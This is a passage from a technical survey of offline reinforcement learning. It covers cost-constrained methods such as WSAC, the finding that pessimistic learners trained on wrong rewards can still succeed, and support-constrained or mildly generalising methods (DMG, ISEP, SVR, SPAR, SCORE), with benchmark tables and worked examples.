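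*A Primal-Dual-Critic Algorithm for Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2023) therefore assumes that the data cover all candidate policies. This is especially unrealistic when there are cost limits, because the data would have to include dangerous actions. Wei and colleagues conjecture that primal-dual methods cannot avoid the assumption. WSAC fixes λ in advance, and its proof requires only that the data cover the reference policy.

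The conjecture is too broad, because a dual variable does not by itself require full coverage. *A Primal-Dual Algorithm for Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Linear MDPs* (2024) works with partial coverage in linear problems. *Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Data Coverage* (Ko, Tewari and Hong, 2025) does the same for general function classes and needs coverage of just one optimal policy. Its method, PDOCRL, optimises over the ratios of a policy's visit frequencies to those in the data. It sets an upper bound on these ratios, which avoids evaluating policies that leave the data. Ko and colleagues agree that evaluating such policies is the obstacle for ordinary primal-dual actor-critic methods.

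They also dispute that WSAC is computationally efficient, because each critic step has to solve a min-max problem, minimising over critics and maximising over weightings. This problem is intractable for general function classes.

### The continuous-control experiments

The neural-network version of WSAC drops much of the theory. It replaces the weighted error with ATAC's squared error to make computation easier. It compares the policy only with recorded actions, so the experiments do not test any other reference policy. In training, λ starts at 1 and can rise to 20.

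Wei and colleagues used four tasks from DSRL, a public collection of recorded data for learning under cost limits. In BallCircle and CarCircle, a ball or car earns reward for circling fast near a boundary and incurs cost for crossing it. In PointButton and PointPush, a small robot presses a button or pushes a box while avoiding hazards. Each cell shows reward and cost, with costs scaled so that the limit is 1, and an asterisk marks a cost above the limit.

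| Method | BallCircle | CarCircle | PointButton | PointPush |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of all data | 0.70 / 0.95 | 0.57 / 1.43* | 0.26 / 1.75* | 0.13 / 0.67 |
| Imitation of safe data | 0.61 / 0.49 | 0.57 / 0.65 | 0.12 / 0.69 | 0.20 / 1.35* |
| BCQ with adaptive λ | 0.73 / 0.82 | 0.79 / 1.19* | 0.36 / 1.76* | 0.16 / 1.01* |
| BEAR with adaptive λ | 0.80 / 1.23* | 0.84 / 1.87* | 0.32 / 1.71* | 0.12 / 0.90 |
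| CPQ | 0.62 / 0.76 | 0.67 / 0.28 | 0.43 / 3.10* | −0.01 / 2.39* |
| COptiDICE | 0.71 / 1.13* | 0.49 / 1.52* | 0.15 / 1.92* | 0.07 / 1.18* |
| WSAC | 0.75 / 0.27 | 0.68 / 0.59 | 0.13 / 0.67 | 0.07 / 0.52 |

WSAC is the only method that stayed within the cost limit on all four tasks, and it had the highest reward of the safe methods on three. However, on both Point tasks its reward was about half that of imitating all the data. Imitation approximates the behaviour policy, so these results conflict with the aim of never falling below that policy's reward. WSAC reduced cost partly by giving up reward, and on PointPush imitation was already within the limit.

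A second comparison averages results over three cost limits per task. WSAC's average cost was again below the limit on every task, but its reward on PointPush was 0.07, while BCQ had a reward of 0.23 at a cost of 0.99. On CarCircle, WSAC had a reward of 0.65, while the Constrained Decision Transformer (CDT), a sequence model that takes target reward and cost as inputs, had a reward of 0.75 at a cost of 0.95.

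Wei and colleagues also tested the algorithm with parts removed, on a small problem with a cost limit of 0.1. Without the weighted Bellman error, the average cost rose from 0.014 to 0.323 and the average reward fell from 0.788 to 0.684. Removing the one-sided penalty changed neither average. The experiment therefore supports using the weighted Bellman error, which the neural-network version leaves out. It gives no evidence that the one-sided penalty, which is meant to replace primal-dual training, helps.

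### Results from 2025 and 2026

Adaptive weights can work well. In *Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Chemingui, Deshwal and colleagues (2025) repeatedly choose λ from five values between 0 and 5, with a few steps of ordinary offline training between choices. At a limit of 5, far stricter than the 40 in WSAC's main test, their method was the only one of nine to stay within the limit on all eight tasks. PDOCRL was also the only method to meet the limits on every task in its own tests, although its average reward was 0.30, against 0.52 for imitation of safe data. *Semi-gradient DICE for Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that a third method was the only one in its comparison to meet the limits on every task. None of these comparisons includes WSAC, so they don't test its results.

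Choosing the data may matter as much as choosing the algorithm. In *Certified Safety Curation*, Haroon and Fleming (2026) found that imitating only trajectories with an acceptable total cost kept the policy within budget on 12 of 15 tasks. In one navigation task with a budget of 25, this lowered the cost from 36.9 to 12.6, but also the reward from 17.5 to 10.4. CDT exceeded the budget on eight tasks even when they set its cost target to a fifth of the budget. Their own method, which selects trajectories using comparisons of short clips and 200 yes-or-no labels, also met the budget on 12 tasks. It can certify that at most a quarter of the selected trajectories are unsafe, but this guarantee doesn't cover the resulting policy.

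*Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) uses an absolute limit instead of a relative one. The method caps how much more likely the new policy can be to take any action than a safe reference policy, and it sets the cap using the reference's data. The reference must already meet the limit and give some probability to every action the new policy might take. The guarantee controls the average risk of an action, not the risk in each case.

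DSRL's test is an average too, as *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026) points out. A policy with no cost in nine episodes and eight times the limit in the tenth would pass, because its average cost is 0.8 times the limit. A careful operator's log may contain no violations, which leaves a cost critic with no examples of what to avoid. *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* (2026) addresses this case by giving the learner a description of the constraint along with the safe data.

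## Training on wrong rewards: what pessimism does by itself

Training on a log without violations can still produce a careful policy, because pessimism discourages the policy from entering states missing from the log, whatever the recorded rewards are. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues tested the strength of this effect by training standard offline methods on deliberately wrong rewards.

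They used 15 D4RL datasets, five each from Hopper, Walker2d and HalfCheetah. In each they replaced the true rewards with zeros, with random numbers between 0 and 1, or with the true rewards multiplied by −1. They then trained ATAC, PSPI and three other methods with ten random seeds, and scored the resulting policies by the true reward. These are some of ATAC's scores:

| Dataset | Behaviour policy | Imitation | True rewards | Zero | Random | Negated |
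|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| hopper-medium | 44.3 | 53.3 | 84.8 | 94.0 | 92.3 | 91.5 |
| hopper-medium-replay | 15.0 | 26.7 | 101.5 | 65.7 | 77.2 | 48.1 |
| hopper-medium-expert | 64.8 | 53.6 | 104.2 | 106.4 | 92.2 | 90.4 |
| walker2d-medium | 62.0 | 68.1 | 86.8 | 76.6 | 76.8 | 72.7 |
| walker2d-medium-replay | 14.8 | 19.3 | 85.7 | 67.2 | 66.5 | 42.3 |
| walker2d-expert | 107.1 | 108.3 | 110.2 | 108.0 | 107.1 | 107.8 |
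| halfcheetah-medium | 40.7 | 42.2 | 51.2 | 43.1 | 43.0 | 41.4 |
| halfcheetah-medium-expert | 64.4 | 67.9 | 91.5 | 46.4 | 44.9 | 41.0 |

Hopper's true reward is 1 point for each step the robot stays upright, plus its forward speed, minus a small penalty for effort. The negated reward therefore penalises staying upright and moving forward. On hopper-medium, ATAC scored above 90 with each of the three wrong rewards, which is higher than its score with the true reward and twice the behaviour policy's score. Imitation scored only 53.3, so it cannot explain these results.

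A Hopper run ends when the robot falls or after 1,000 steps. The recorded runs in hopper-medium last 457 steps on average, while the policies ATAC trained on wrong rewards lasted more than 997.

### Where wrong rewards did harm

On halfcheetah-medium-expert, ATAC's score fell from 91.5 to between 41 and 46.4, well below the behaviour policy. HalfCheetah runs never end early, so good and bad recordings all last 1,000 steps, and avoiding unrecorded states does not favour the good ones.

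The medium-replay data come from many policies, so they contain several ways to stay upright. With negated rewards on hopper-medium-replay, PSPI's policies stayed upright for all 1,000 steps but scored only 31.0. A motionless robot would score about the same, so these policies had probably learned to stand still.

On walker2d-medium, CQL scored 81.4 with true rewards and between 1.2 and 14.5 with wrong ones, but the wrong rewards may not have caused the drop. In the wrong-reward runs on Hopper and Walker2d, Li and colleagues also removed the transitions in which the robot falls. When they removed these transitions but kept the true rewards, CQL scored 2.1. They suggest that training becomes less stable without signals that mark the end of a run.

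Removing the falls usually made little difference for ATAC and PSPI. But on hopper-random, ATAC scored 5.6 with the original data and 18.8 with the falls removed and the true rewards kept. Its score of 22.6 with zero rewards is therefore due more to removing the falls than to zeroing the rewards.

### Two kinds of recording

Suppose a robot's task is to walk for 100 steps. In 10 recordings it takes short steps and completes all 100. In another 90 it lunges forward, and the operator stops it after 20 steps, just before it would fall. The true reward is 1 per step.

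The log contains nothing about what follows the twentieth step of a lunge. A pessimistic critic can therefore assume the worst for the remaining 80 steps, say −2 per step, or −160 in total. Without discounting, its estimates are:

| Rewards in the log | Short steps | Lunging |
|---|---|---|
| True, 1 per step | 100 | 20 − 160 = −140 |
| Zero | 0 | −160 |
| Random, average 0.5 | 50 | 10 − 160 = −150 |
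| Negated, −1 per step | −100 | −20 − 160 = −180 |

Short steps do best in every row. A learner that imitated the data would lunge 90 per cent of the time. A learner that assumed rewards stop when a recording ends would also choose to lunge when the rewards were negated, because −20 is better than −100.

The pessimism must be strong enough to outweigh the wrong rewards. If the worst case were only −1 per step, both choices would be worth −100 under negated rewards. For ATAC and PSPI, Li and colleagues let the critic's training targets fall to at least twice the worst return the logged rewards could produce.

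They call the tendency to stay within the data a survival instinct. Jiang and Xie likewise contrast pessimism, which keeps a policy within the current data distribution, with the optimism that encourages exploration in online learning. Staying within the data produces good behaviour here because the longer recordings are also the better ones. The falls had to be removed because, if the log contained them as final states, a policy could stay within the data by falling.

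Shorter records can also mean better outcomes. On a hospital ward, records often stop because the patient has recovered and gone home. Suppose an effective drug gets patients home after 20 days and an ineffective one keeps them in for 100. If the critic assigns −2 to each unrecorded day, it rates the ineffective drug higher unless the reward for recovery exceeds 160 points. Even correct rewards may then fail to produce the right policy. The hospital can avoid this by marking discharge as a final state with a known value.

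Li and colleagues ran a similar test on 15 simulated robot-arm tasks from the Meta-World collection. They marked reaching the goal as a final state, while failed attempts timed out after 500 steps. On peg insertion, ATAC succeeded 92 per cent of the time with negated rewards and 82 per cent with true rewards, compared with 58 per cent for imitation. But on opening a drawer, ATAC's success rate fell from 72 per cent with true rewards to 35 per cent when all rewards were set to zero.

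The marker identifies the successful recordings, so the learner still has information about the task without the rewards. Li and colleagues note that the original Meta-World data, which has no such markers, generally lacks this helpful bias.

### The formal result

The theorem has one condition on the algorithm and one on the data. The algorithm must be R-admissible, meaning that, given enough data, its policy does nearly as well as any policy the data cover, under every data-consistent reward function. A reward function is data-consistent if it agrees with the logged rewards on all recorded state-action pairs and takes any values between −R and 1 elsewhere.

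One such function subtracts a large penalty whenever the policy leaves the data. A policy that never leaves incurs no penalty, and the learned policy has to do nearly as well, so it can leave only rarely. Suppose a task lasts 100 steps, the logged rewards lie between −1 and 1, and the penalty is 10,000. Leaving the data can gain at most 200 points in logged reward, while a policy that leaves with probability p loses at least 10,000p on average. The probability of leaving is therefore at most 2 per cent, plus a small allowance for learning error.

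An admissible algorithm thus approximately maximises the logged reward subject to staying within the data, a constraint it was never given. Li and colleagues prove that ATAC, PSPI, ARMOR and several other methods are admissible in problems with finitely many states and actions. CQL is not on their list.

The theorem assumes that the data have a positive bias and cover an optimal policy. Positive bias means that, for a given class of wrong rewards, every policy that nearly solves this constrained problem is nearly optimal under the true reward. Under these assumptions, an admissible algorithm trained on any reward in the class learns a nearly optimal policy.

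Li and colleagues call offline learning "doubly robust" because it can succeed if either the rewards are correct or the data have a positive bias. However, the definition of positive bias contains much of the conclusion, and a user without the true rewards cannot directly check whether the data meet it. Li and colleagues also give more concrete sufficient conditions, such as every full-length recording being nearly optimal or the data coming from an optimal policy.

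Data can be good for imitation without satisfying the condition. Suppose skilled doctors give a harmful dose to one patient in a hundred. A policy that imitates them will make the mistake just as rarely. But the dose is within the data's support, so a learner trained on wrong rewards might give it to every patient.

### Safety without cost labels

If the log contains only safe states and some policy can stay within them, the theorem implies that an admissible algorithm will learn a policy that rarely reaches an unsafe state. Li and colleagues tested this on 16 datasets from the collection used to test WSAC. They deleted every transition with a cost and ran ATAC and PSPI on the rest with the true rewards.

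ATAC stayed within the cost limit on 9 of the 16 tasks, counting one at exactly the limit. The best published constrained method for each task, which Li and colleagues used as a comparison, stayed within the limit on 7. But on the four circling tasks, ATAC's cost was 2.8 to 6 times the limit. Each result comes from only three seeds, and β was chosen by running the policies in the simulator.

### A control for claims of improvement

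When a learned policy beats the behaviour policy on a benchmark, the gain may come from the rewards or from the way the data were collected. To separate the two, researchers can train the same method on the same data with uninformative rewards. The next table shows the results of this test for ATAC with zero rewards. All gains are over the behaviour policy. For Hopper and Walker2d, the true-reward scores come from the runs with falls removed, so that only the rewards differ.

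| Dataset | Gain with true rewards | Gain with zero rewards | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| hopper-medium | 43.8 | 49.7 | −5.9 |
| hopper-medium-replay | 84.4 | 50.7 | 33.7 |
| walker2d-medium | 24.4 | 14.6 | 9.8 |
| walker2d-medium-replay | 65.4 | 52.4 | 13.0 |
| halfcheetah-medium | 10.5 | 2.4 | 8.1 |
| halfcheetah-medium-expert | 27.1 | −18.0 | 45.1 |

On hopper-medium, the true rewards added nothing to what pessimism and the data achieved without them, but on halfcheetah-medium-expert the whole gain depended on them. The halfcheetah result is therefore much better evidence that ATAC can improve a policy by maximising reward, although the hopper gain is larger.

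The split depends on which wrong reward serves as the control. On hopper-medium-replay, the gain without true rewards is 50.7 with zeros but 33.1 with negated rewards. Li and colleagues use the lowest score from the three wrong rewards to estimate a dataset's bias:

estimated bias = best possible score / (best possible score − lowest wrong-reward score).

If the best possible score is 100, the estimate from ATAC's results is 11.8 for hopper-medium and 1.7 for halfcheetah-medium-expert. The estimate is infinite if the lowest score reaches the best possible score.

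In their own control, the policies trained on wrong rewards still benefited indirectly from the true ones, because β was chosen by comparing true returns. They picked it from four values, separately for each dataset and each kind of reward, using two seeds. Choosing from two seeds is also noisy. PSPI with random rewards on hopper-medium-expert averaged 101.1 during tuning but 58.8 in the final ten runs. A stricter control would fix β in advance or choose it from the log alone.

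### Related findings

*Offline Preference-Based Apprenticeship Learning* (2021) had already reported that zero or constant rewards often sufficed on D4RL's expert data. Its later version, *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Shin, Dragan and Brown, 2023), gives detailed results for advantage-weighted regression (AWR), which imitates recorded actions but gives more weight to those that seem better. On halfcheetah-medium, AWR had a return of 4,096 with true rewards and 3,898 with zeros, but in a medium-sized maze the same change lowered its score from 134.6 to 34.5. The maze data show journeys to randomly chosen places, so without rewards nothing identifies the intended destination.

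These results need a different explanation from ATAC's. Shin and colleagues show that AWR becomes plain imitation when all rewards are zero, so a small drop means only that AWR had gained little over imitation. A small drop can also occur when AWR performs badly with both sets of rewards. On halfcheetah-medium-expert, its return was 670 with true rewards and 561 with zeros, but both correspond to D4RL scores below 8, far below the behaviour policy's 64.4. The control is therefore informative only alongside the scores of the behaviour policy and of imitation.

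The problem is especially serious for research on learning rewards from human preferences, since a badly learned reward can still produce a good score. *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Choi, Jung and colleagues, 2024) therefore introduced new datasets, built mainly from the varied experience of agents still in training. On a box-closing task, the offline method IQL succeeded 93 per cent of the time with true rewards, but only 10 per cent with rewards that a standard method had learned from 500 comparisons.

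In the experiments by Li and colleagues, IQL succeeded on a box-closing task from the same benchmark 58 per cent of the time when trained with true rewards and 54 per cent when trained with all rewards set to zero. Their data came from a scripted policy and noisy versions of it. How much the rewards matter thus depends on the data as well as on the task and the algorithm.

### When the effect helps and when it misleads

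Li and colleagues see a use for this effect where good rewards are hard to specify, or where collecting examples of failure would be unethical because, for example, it would harm patients. In such cases, designers could choose the data carefully and rely on a rough reward.

The usual advice is to seek broader data coverage because, with correct rewards, it allows a method to compete with more policies. When the rewards are poor, broader coverage can make the result worse by also giving the method more bad policies to choose from.

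The same effect can make a policy hard to correct. Li and colleagues warn that if a log reflects gender or racial bias, changing the rewards may not remove that bias from the learned policy. For example, if doctors never offered a certain treatment to one group of patients, a pessimistic learner will tend not to offer it to them either, however high the reward for their recovery.

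## Choosing actions the data does not contain: mild generalisation and support constraints

A pessimistic learner that never chooses an action missing from the log may be passing up a good one, but the log cannot show whether it is. In the earlier three-action example, A gives a reward of 0.4, B gives 0.8, and C never appears in the log. Suppose C gives 1 in one world and 0 in another. Both worlds produce the same logs with the same probabilities, so an algorithm that learns only from the log chooses C with the same probability p in both. If it chooses B the rest of the time, its expected reward is 0.2p higher than that of always choosing B in the first world and 0.8p lower in the second. It can be sure of doing no worse than always choosing B only if p = 0, however many records of A and B the log contains.

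A learner can copy an unrecorded action C from a reference policy, as ARMOR does. But to justify preferring C to a recorded action B, it must assume something about how the values of unrecorded actions relate to those of recorded ones.

### What smoothness can guarantee

One such assumption limits how fast values change. Values are Lipschitz with constant K if two actions a distance d apart differ in value by at most Kd. With K = 2, if one dose is worth 6, a dose 0.25 units away is worth between 5.5 and 6.5. Switching to the second dose loses at most 0.5, but it may gain nothing.

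Having more recorded actions doesn't change this. The guaranteed value of an unrecorded action is the maximum, over all recorded actions, of the recorded value minus K times the distance between the two actions, so it can never exceed the best recorded value. It is consistent with the log and the limit K for every unrecorded action to have exactly its guaranteed value, in which case none of them beats the best recorded action.

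Guaranteeing a gain requires knowing which way values rise. Suppose the value has slope g at a recorded action, and the slope changes by at most H per unit of distance. A step of length d in the rising direction then gains at least

gd − Hd²/2.

The guaranteed gain is largest at d = g/H. With g = 1 and H = 4, a step of 0.25 gains at least 0.25 − 0.125 = 0.125. The guaranteed gain falls to zero at a step of 0.5, and longer steps may result in a loss.

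Both numbers are hard to obtain. Suppose the ward's low dose is 1 unit, with a value of 5, and the middle dose is 2 units, with a value of 6. The average slope between them is 1, but the slope at 2 units may be lower by up to H/2. If H = 1, the slope at 2 units is at least 0.5, and a dose of 2.5 units is worth at least 6.125. If H = 4, the slope at 2 units could be −1, so we can't conclude from the two values that a higher dose would be better.

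Recorded doses that are closer together determine the slope better, but only with far more data. Suppose doses of 1.9 and 2 units differ in value by 0.1, and recovery scores have a standard deviation of 2. Estimating that difference with a standard error of 0.02 takes 20,000 patients on each dose. The log can't establish H, because it would not show a narrow dip in value between two recorded doses, though a pharmacologist might know that the drug has no such dip.

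In a task with many decisions, the assumption must hold in every state the new policy reaches, including states missing from the log. If it does, the total gain in return is the discounted sum of the gains at each step, by the performance difference lemma. With γ = 0.9, an advantage of 0.125 at every step raises the return by 1.25.

### Doubly Mild Generalization

Practical methods replace the known slope with a neural-network critic. Mao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Doubly Mild Generalization for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, argue that such a critic is often reliable close to recorded actions. Their first theorem shows that, under continuity conditions, one small training step on a recorded action changes the critic's value for a nearby unrecorded action roughly as training on the unrecorded action itself would. The error grows with the distance between the two actions. The result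 requires the two actions to have similar rewards and outcomes, which is again an assumption about the world.

The method, DMG, restricts generalisation in two ways. It considers only actions within a distance ε_a of one recorded in the same state, and it gives these nearby actions limited weight in the critic's training target:

target = reward + γ · [ λ · (highest value among nearby actions) + (1 − λ) · (highest value among recorded actions) ].

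In the ward example, suppose the high dose, which the critic overestimates at 9, counts as close to the middle dose, which it rates at 6. With λ = 0.25, the target for waiting at admission is 0.9 × (0.25 × 9 + 0.75 × 6) = 6.08. This is much closer to the correct value of 5.4 than Q-learning's 8.1, but still slightly above the value of treating at once, which is 6. With λ = 0.2, the target falls to 5.94, so treating at once is correctly preferred.

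Mao and colleagues describe λ as reducing the discount factor for generalisation errors from γ to λγ. That describes how an error enters the value of a recorded action. Once there, it spreads to earlier decisions at the full rate γ, through both parts of the target. Their own bound on overestimation reflects this:

λ · ε_a · K · γ/(1 − γ),

where K limits how fast the critic's values change. With γ = 0.99, K = 1 and ε_a = 0.1, the bound is 9.9 at λ = 1 and about 2.5 at λ = 0.25. A smaller λ shrinks it in proportion, but a long task still multiplies the error by 99.

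Another theorem states that DMG's policy does at least as well as the best policy limited to recorded actions. It assumes "oracle generalization", meaning that the critic's values for nearby actions change as if the log contained correct records of them. This assumption gives DMG additional actions with accurate values to choose from, so the theorem does not explain how a critic could learn those values.

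Without that assumption, and with Lipschitz conditions on the critic and on the transition probabilities instead, the guarantee is

J(DMG) ≥ J(best policy limited to recorded actions) − C · K_P · R_max · ε_a/(1 − γ).

K_P is the limit on how fast the transition probabilities change between actions, R_max is the largest reward, and C is an unspecified constant. As in the dose example, limiting the rate of change bounds the loss but does not guarantee a gain. The bound is tightest at ε_a = 0, where DMG uses no unrecorded actions.

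Instead of using a fixed ε_a, the neural-network version trains its actor to maximise the critic's value minus ν times a penalty for departing from the better recorded actions. Over 15 D4RL running datasets, DMG scores a total of 1,182.8, compared with 1,033.1 for IQL, which trains its critic only on recorded actions. On six ant-maze datasets, the totals are 439.4 for DMG and 392.4 for IQL. Adding DMG to two other methods of IQL's type raised their totals on nine running datasets from 725.3 to 792.7 and from 747.5 to 804.2. In the second case, the gains came from the medium and medium-replay data, and all three medium-expert scores fell slightly.

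In the ablations, intermediate values of λ and ν scored best. Raising λ with ν fixed at 0.1 increased the critic's value estimates, which in some cases diverged in several runs. Lowering ν, which lets the actor move farther from the data, also increased the estimates.

These comparisons do not isolate the effect of unseen actions, because DMG also changes how the actor learns. IQL's actor learns by weighted imitation of recorded actions, whereas DMG's actor follows the critic's gradient. Following the gradient can also lead to a recorded action that weighted imitation neglects because it is rare.

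### ISEP

Chen, Zhu and Ji (2026), in *ISEP*, mix the two kinds of value in a similar way. ISEP stands for implicit support expansion via stochastic policy optimization. Its estimate of a state's value is approximately

(1 − p) · (a high estimate from the recorded actions) + p · (the average rating of the current policy's actions).

The actor also has two training targets, the recorded actions and its own highly rated actions. Averaging them can produce a bad action, like the 2-unit dose that no doctor chose in the earlier example. ISEP instead switches between them at random, training on the policy's own actions with probability p and on recorded actions otherwise. The policy is a flow-matching network, which turns random noise into actions and can represent several separate peaks, so it can keep both kinds of action. On the two tasks where Chen and colleagues tested averaging, it did worse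 than switching.

Their safety theorem requires, in every state s,

p ≤ Δ / ( V_max − V*(s) + Δ ), with V_max = 2R_max/(1 − γ).

V*(s) is the best possible value, and Δ is the amount by which the estimate from recorded actions falls short of it. This condition is far stricter than the settings used in practice. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, V_max is 200 and V* is at most 100. If V* = 90 and Δ = 5, p can be at most 0.04. For p = 0.3, Δ would have to be at least 43 even in a state where V* = 100. For p = 0.5, Δ would have to be at least as large as V*, so the estimate from recorded actions would have to be zero or less. Checking the condition also requires knowing how much better the best unrecorded action is, and the log does not contain that information.

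Even when the condition holds, the theorem guarantees only that the estimated value does not exceed V*, and it does not bound the policy's true return. For example, in a state where the best value is 6, a policy that gives the high dose, worth 2, could have an estimated value of 5.9 without contradicting the theorem.

In both of the paper's toy problems, the best action is in the data. The first has 10,000 recorded actions spread evenly over a square, with the best action at one corner and a region of very low reward beyond it. Policies with p = 0.3 or 0.5 settled near the corner, but the policy with p = 1 moved past it into the bad region. The second has two clusters of recorded actions, a poor one with 90 per cent of the data and a good one with 10 per cent. With p = 0 the policy stayed in the poor cluster, and with p = 0.5 it moved to the good one. This shows that ISEP can find good actions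 that are rare in the log, which is useful but does not require choosing actions outside the data.

On nine locomotion datasets, the flow version averaged 91.5, compared with 84.0 for a version with a Gaussian policy and 77.0 for IQL, which corresponds to p = 0. About half of the improvement over IQL came with the more flexible policy. Performance was best at p = 0.3 and 0.5. At 0.9 and above, training diverged and scores were negative.

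### How far the actor should move

An actor can move away from the data in one large step or several small ones. *Is One Step Enough for Offline Policy Improvement?* (Choi, Cho and Hong, 2026) compares the two using TD3+BC, whose imitation term penalises distance from recorded actions. Ordinary TD3+BC applies the overall strength of improvement, T, in one step. The paper's alternative trains a chain of K actors, each with strength T/K. The first stays close to the recorded actions, each later one stays close to its predecessor, and only the last is deployed.

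In the slope example, splitting the move into several steps would not extend the guarantee. After a step of 0.25 with g = 1 and H = 4, the slope may have fallen to zero, so a second step has no guaranteed gain. Taking the first step also adds no records to the data. Choi and colleagues prove that repeated steps can reach policies that no single step can. However, their bound on the improvement subtracts twice the critic's largest error on the policies involved, and the bound does not guarantee that this error is small.

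In practice, four steps tolerated a much larger T. The averages below cover nine running datasets with four seeds each.

| Total strength T | One step | Four steps |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 1.5 | 66.6 | 69.1 |
| 1.5 to 10 | 41.9 | 79.9 |
| 10 to 40 | 19.3 | 41.4 |

The reason may have little to do with moving the anchor. In a control, the second, third and fourth actors all stayed close to the first instead of to their predecessors. This did about as well on average (0.7 points better), but results ranged from 24.9 points worse on hopper-medium to 32.8 points better on halfcheetah-expert.

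The first actor also supplies the actions for the critic's training targets, and in a chain of four it uses only a quarter of T. It stayed closer to the recorded actions than the single large-step actor did. The last actor typically ended about 1.4 times as far from the recorded actions as the first. A method can therefore train its critic on actions close to the data and still deploy a policy that moves further away, which is also the purpose of DMG's λ. Choi and colleagues note that their measurements do not show that the critic became more accurate.

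Someone with only logged data would still have to choose T. When T was chosen using two of the three robots and tested on the third, four steps averaged 78.4 and one step averaged 74.8. Four steps scored 17.1 points higher than one step on Hopper but 8.9 points lower on HalfCheetah.

### Staying inside the support

The opposite approach is to rule out unsupported actions entirely and look for the best policy that uses only the remaining actions. A year before DMG, *Supported Value Regularization for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Mao, Zhang and colleagues) introduced SVR. This method pushes the value of every action outside the support towards the lowest possible return, but does not push down the values of supported actions.

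SVR's penalty does this without a list of unsupported actions. SVR averages the penalty over a distribution that covers all actions, then subtracts the average over recorded actions, reweighted to match that distribution. Suppose the distribution gives each of the ward's three doses a probability of 1/3. Among the patients who waited, five sixths got the low dose and one sixth the middle dose, so their reweighting factors are 0.4 and 2. Each recorded dose then has a weight of 1/3 in both averages and cancels, which leaves a penalty only on the high dose.

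With finitely many states and exact calculations, SVR improves the policy every round until it reaches the best one within the data's support. Mao and colleagues demonstrated this in a maze after deleting all records of moving right in one corner. SVR found the best route that avoids those moves, while ordinary policy iteration overestimated values and performed poorly. Mao and colleagues say one cannot hope for a better policy than SVR's without information beyond the data, which agrees with the two-worlds argument.

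However, an action can be in the support and still be unsafe. A single lucky record is enough to put an action in the support, and such records caused errors in ordinary planning in the SPIBB experiments. SVR's theorem avoids this problem by assuming that the values of supported actions are exact.

SVR totals 1,200.5 on the same 15 running datasets where DMG totals 1,182.8. The gap of about one point per dataset is weak evidence that SVR is better, but the totals show that a method designed to suppress unsupported actions can score as well as one designed to use them.

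*SPAR* (Zhao, Pan and colleagues, 2026) starts from a frozen policy that imitates the data and compares two ways of learning a correction to its actions. SPAR-MLP learns the correction by gradient ascent on the critic. SPAR-PROJ trains a generative model on the differences between recorded actions and the imitation policy's actions, then draws corrections from this model and imitates them, giving more weight to the highly rated ones. A weighted average of two such corrections stays close to the set the model can generate. If that set is a smooth surface with curvature at most κ and the two corrections are a distance d apart, their average is at most κd²/8 from the surface, which is 0.005 for κ = 1 and d = 0.2.

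| Dataset | Imitation | SPAR-MLP (climbs the slope) | SPAR-PROJ (samples corrections) |
|---|---|---|---|
| halfcheetah-medium-replay | 40.5 | 50.9 | 43.6 |
| hopper-medium-replay | 42.9 | 101.9 | 70.4 |
| walker2d-medium-replay | 53.3 | 94.0 | 72.4 |
| halfcheetah-medium-expert | 63.1 | 85.2 | 97.0 |
| hopper-medium-expert | 55.2 | 1.1 | 108.7 |
| walker2d-medium-expert | 109.7 | 0.0 | 113.4 |
| pen-cloned | 50.4 | 0.1 | 76.2 |
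| pen-human | 53.5 | 0.1 | 62.7 |

Gradient ascent worked better on the varied medium-replay data but collapsed on most of the other datasets. Zhao and colleagues attribute the collapse partly to averaging between different good actions. Averaging is unlikely to be the whole explanation on walker2d-medium-expert, because the imitation policy also has a single peak and scored 109.7 there.

Both versions have a final safeguard that applies a correction only if a pessimistic critic predicts an improvement of more than 1 per cent. It did not prevent the collapse. It relies on the same critic that guided the correction, so an action whose value the critic overestimates passes the check.

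### Improving a robot in simulation

A simulator can supply results for actions missing from the real-world data, but those results may be wrong. In *Support-Constrained RL Enables Real-World Policy Improvement without Real-World Experience*, Yu, Huey and colleagues (2026) use a support constraint to limit the damage from such errors.

In one toy example, a robot arm has to reach a lightbulb. A barrier blocks the direct path in reality but is missing from the simulator. The existing policy, learned from real demonstrations, avoids the barrier by slow, roundabout routes and sometimes misses the lightbulb. Unrestricted training in the simulator finds the direct path, which fails on the real robot. Training that keeps the new policy's probabilities close to the existing policy's preserves the slow routes. A support constraint lets the new policy always take the fastest of the routes the existing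 policy already uses.

The SCORE method starts with a flow policy trained on 90 to 170 demonstrations per task. This base policy turns an observation and a random noise vector into an action. SCORE freezes it and trains a second network, in simulation, to choose the noise. The strict version changes only the noise, so every action is one the base policy could have produced. The full version also adds a small correction to the action, which can take it slightly outside the range of actions the base policy can produce.

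The theory calls a state-action pair realizable if some policy can reach it in the real world, and it makes three assumptions:

- The simulator ranks realizable policies in the same order as the real world.
- Actions within some distance of the base policy's actions are also realizable. Only the full version needs this.
- Changing the probabilities of the base policy's actions never leads to an unrealizable pair.

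Among the supported policies, the one that performs best in the simulator then also performs best in reality. As in the earlier safety proofs, the base policy is one of the candidates, so the chosen policy performs no worse than the base policy.

The first assumption rules out most of the simulator errors that could matter. On the cube-pinching task, the strict version succeeded in 97.6 per cent of simulated trials and the full version in 96.6 per cent, but on the real robot the strict version succeeded in 15 of 20 trials and the full version in all 20. The third assumption depends on what counts as support. Yu and colleagues use a bell-curve base policy to prove that staying close to the base policy's probabilities can exclude the best policy. A bell curve gives some probability to every action, so a support constraint on that policy excludes nothing. In the experiments, the policy is limited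 to actions the frozen network can generate, and an unusual noise vector might still produce an action unlike any demonstration.

The real-world tests used a multi-fingered hand on a robot arm. The table gives success rates in per cent. "Unrestricted" means training the base policy in simulation without a constraint. "Correction only" means adding a small correction without choosing the noise.

| Task | Trials | Base | Unrestricted | Correction only | SCORE, strict | SCORE, full |
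|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp a bottle | 24 | 91.7 | 50.0 | 87.5 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Grasp a cup | 15 | 46.7 | 0.0 | 93.3 | 86.7 | 100.0 |
| Pinch a cube | 20 | 30.0 | 35.0 | 80.0 | 75.0 | 100.0 |
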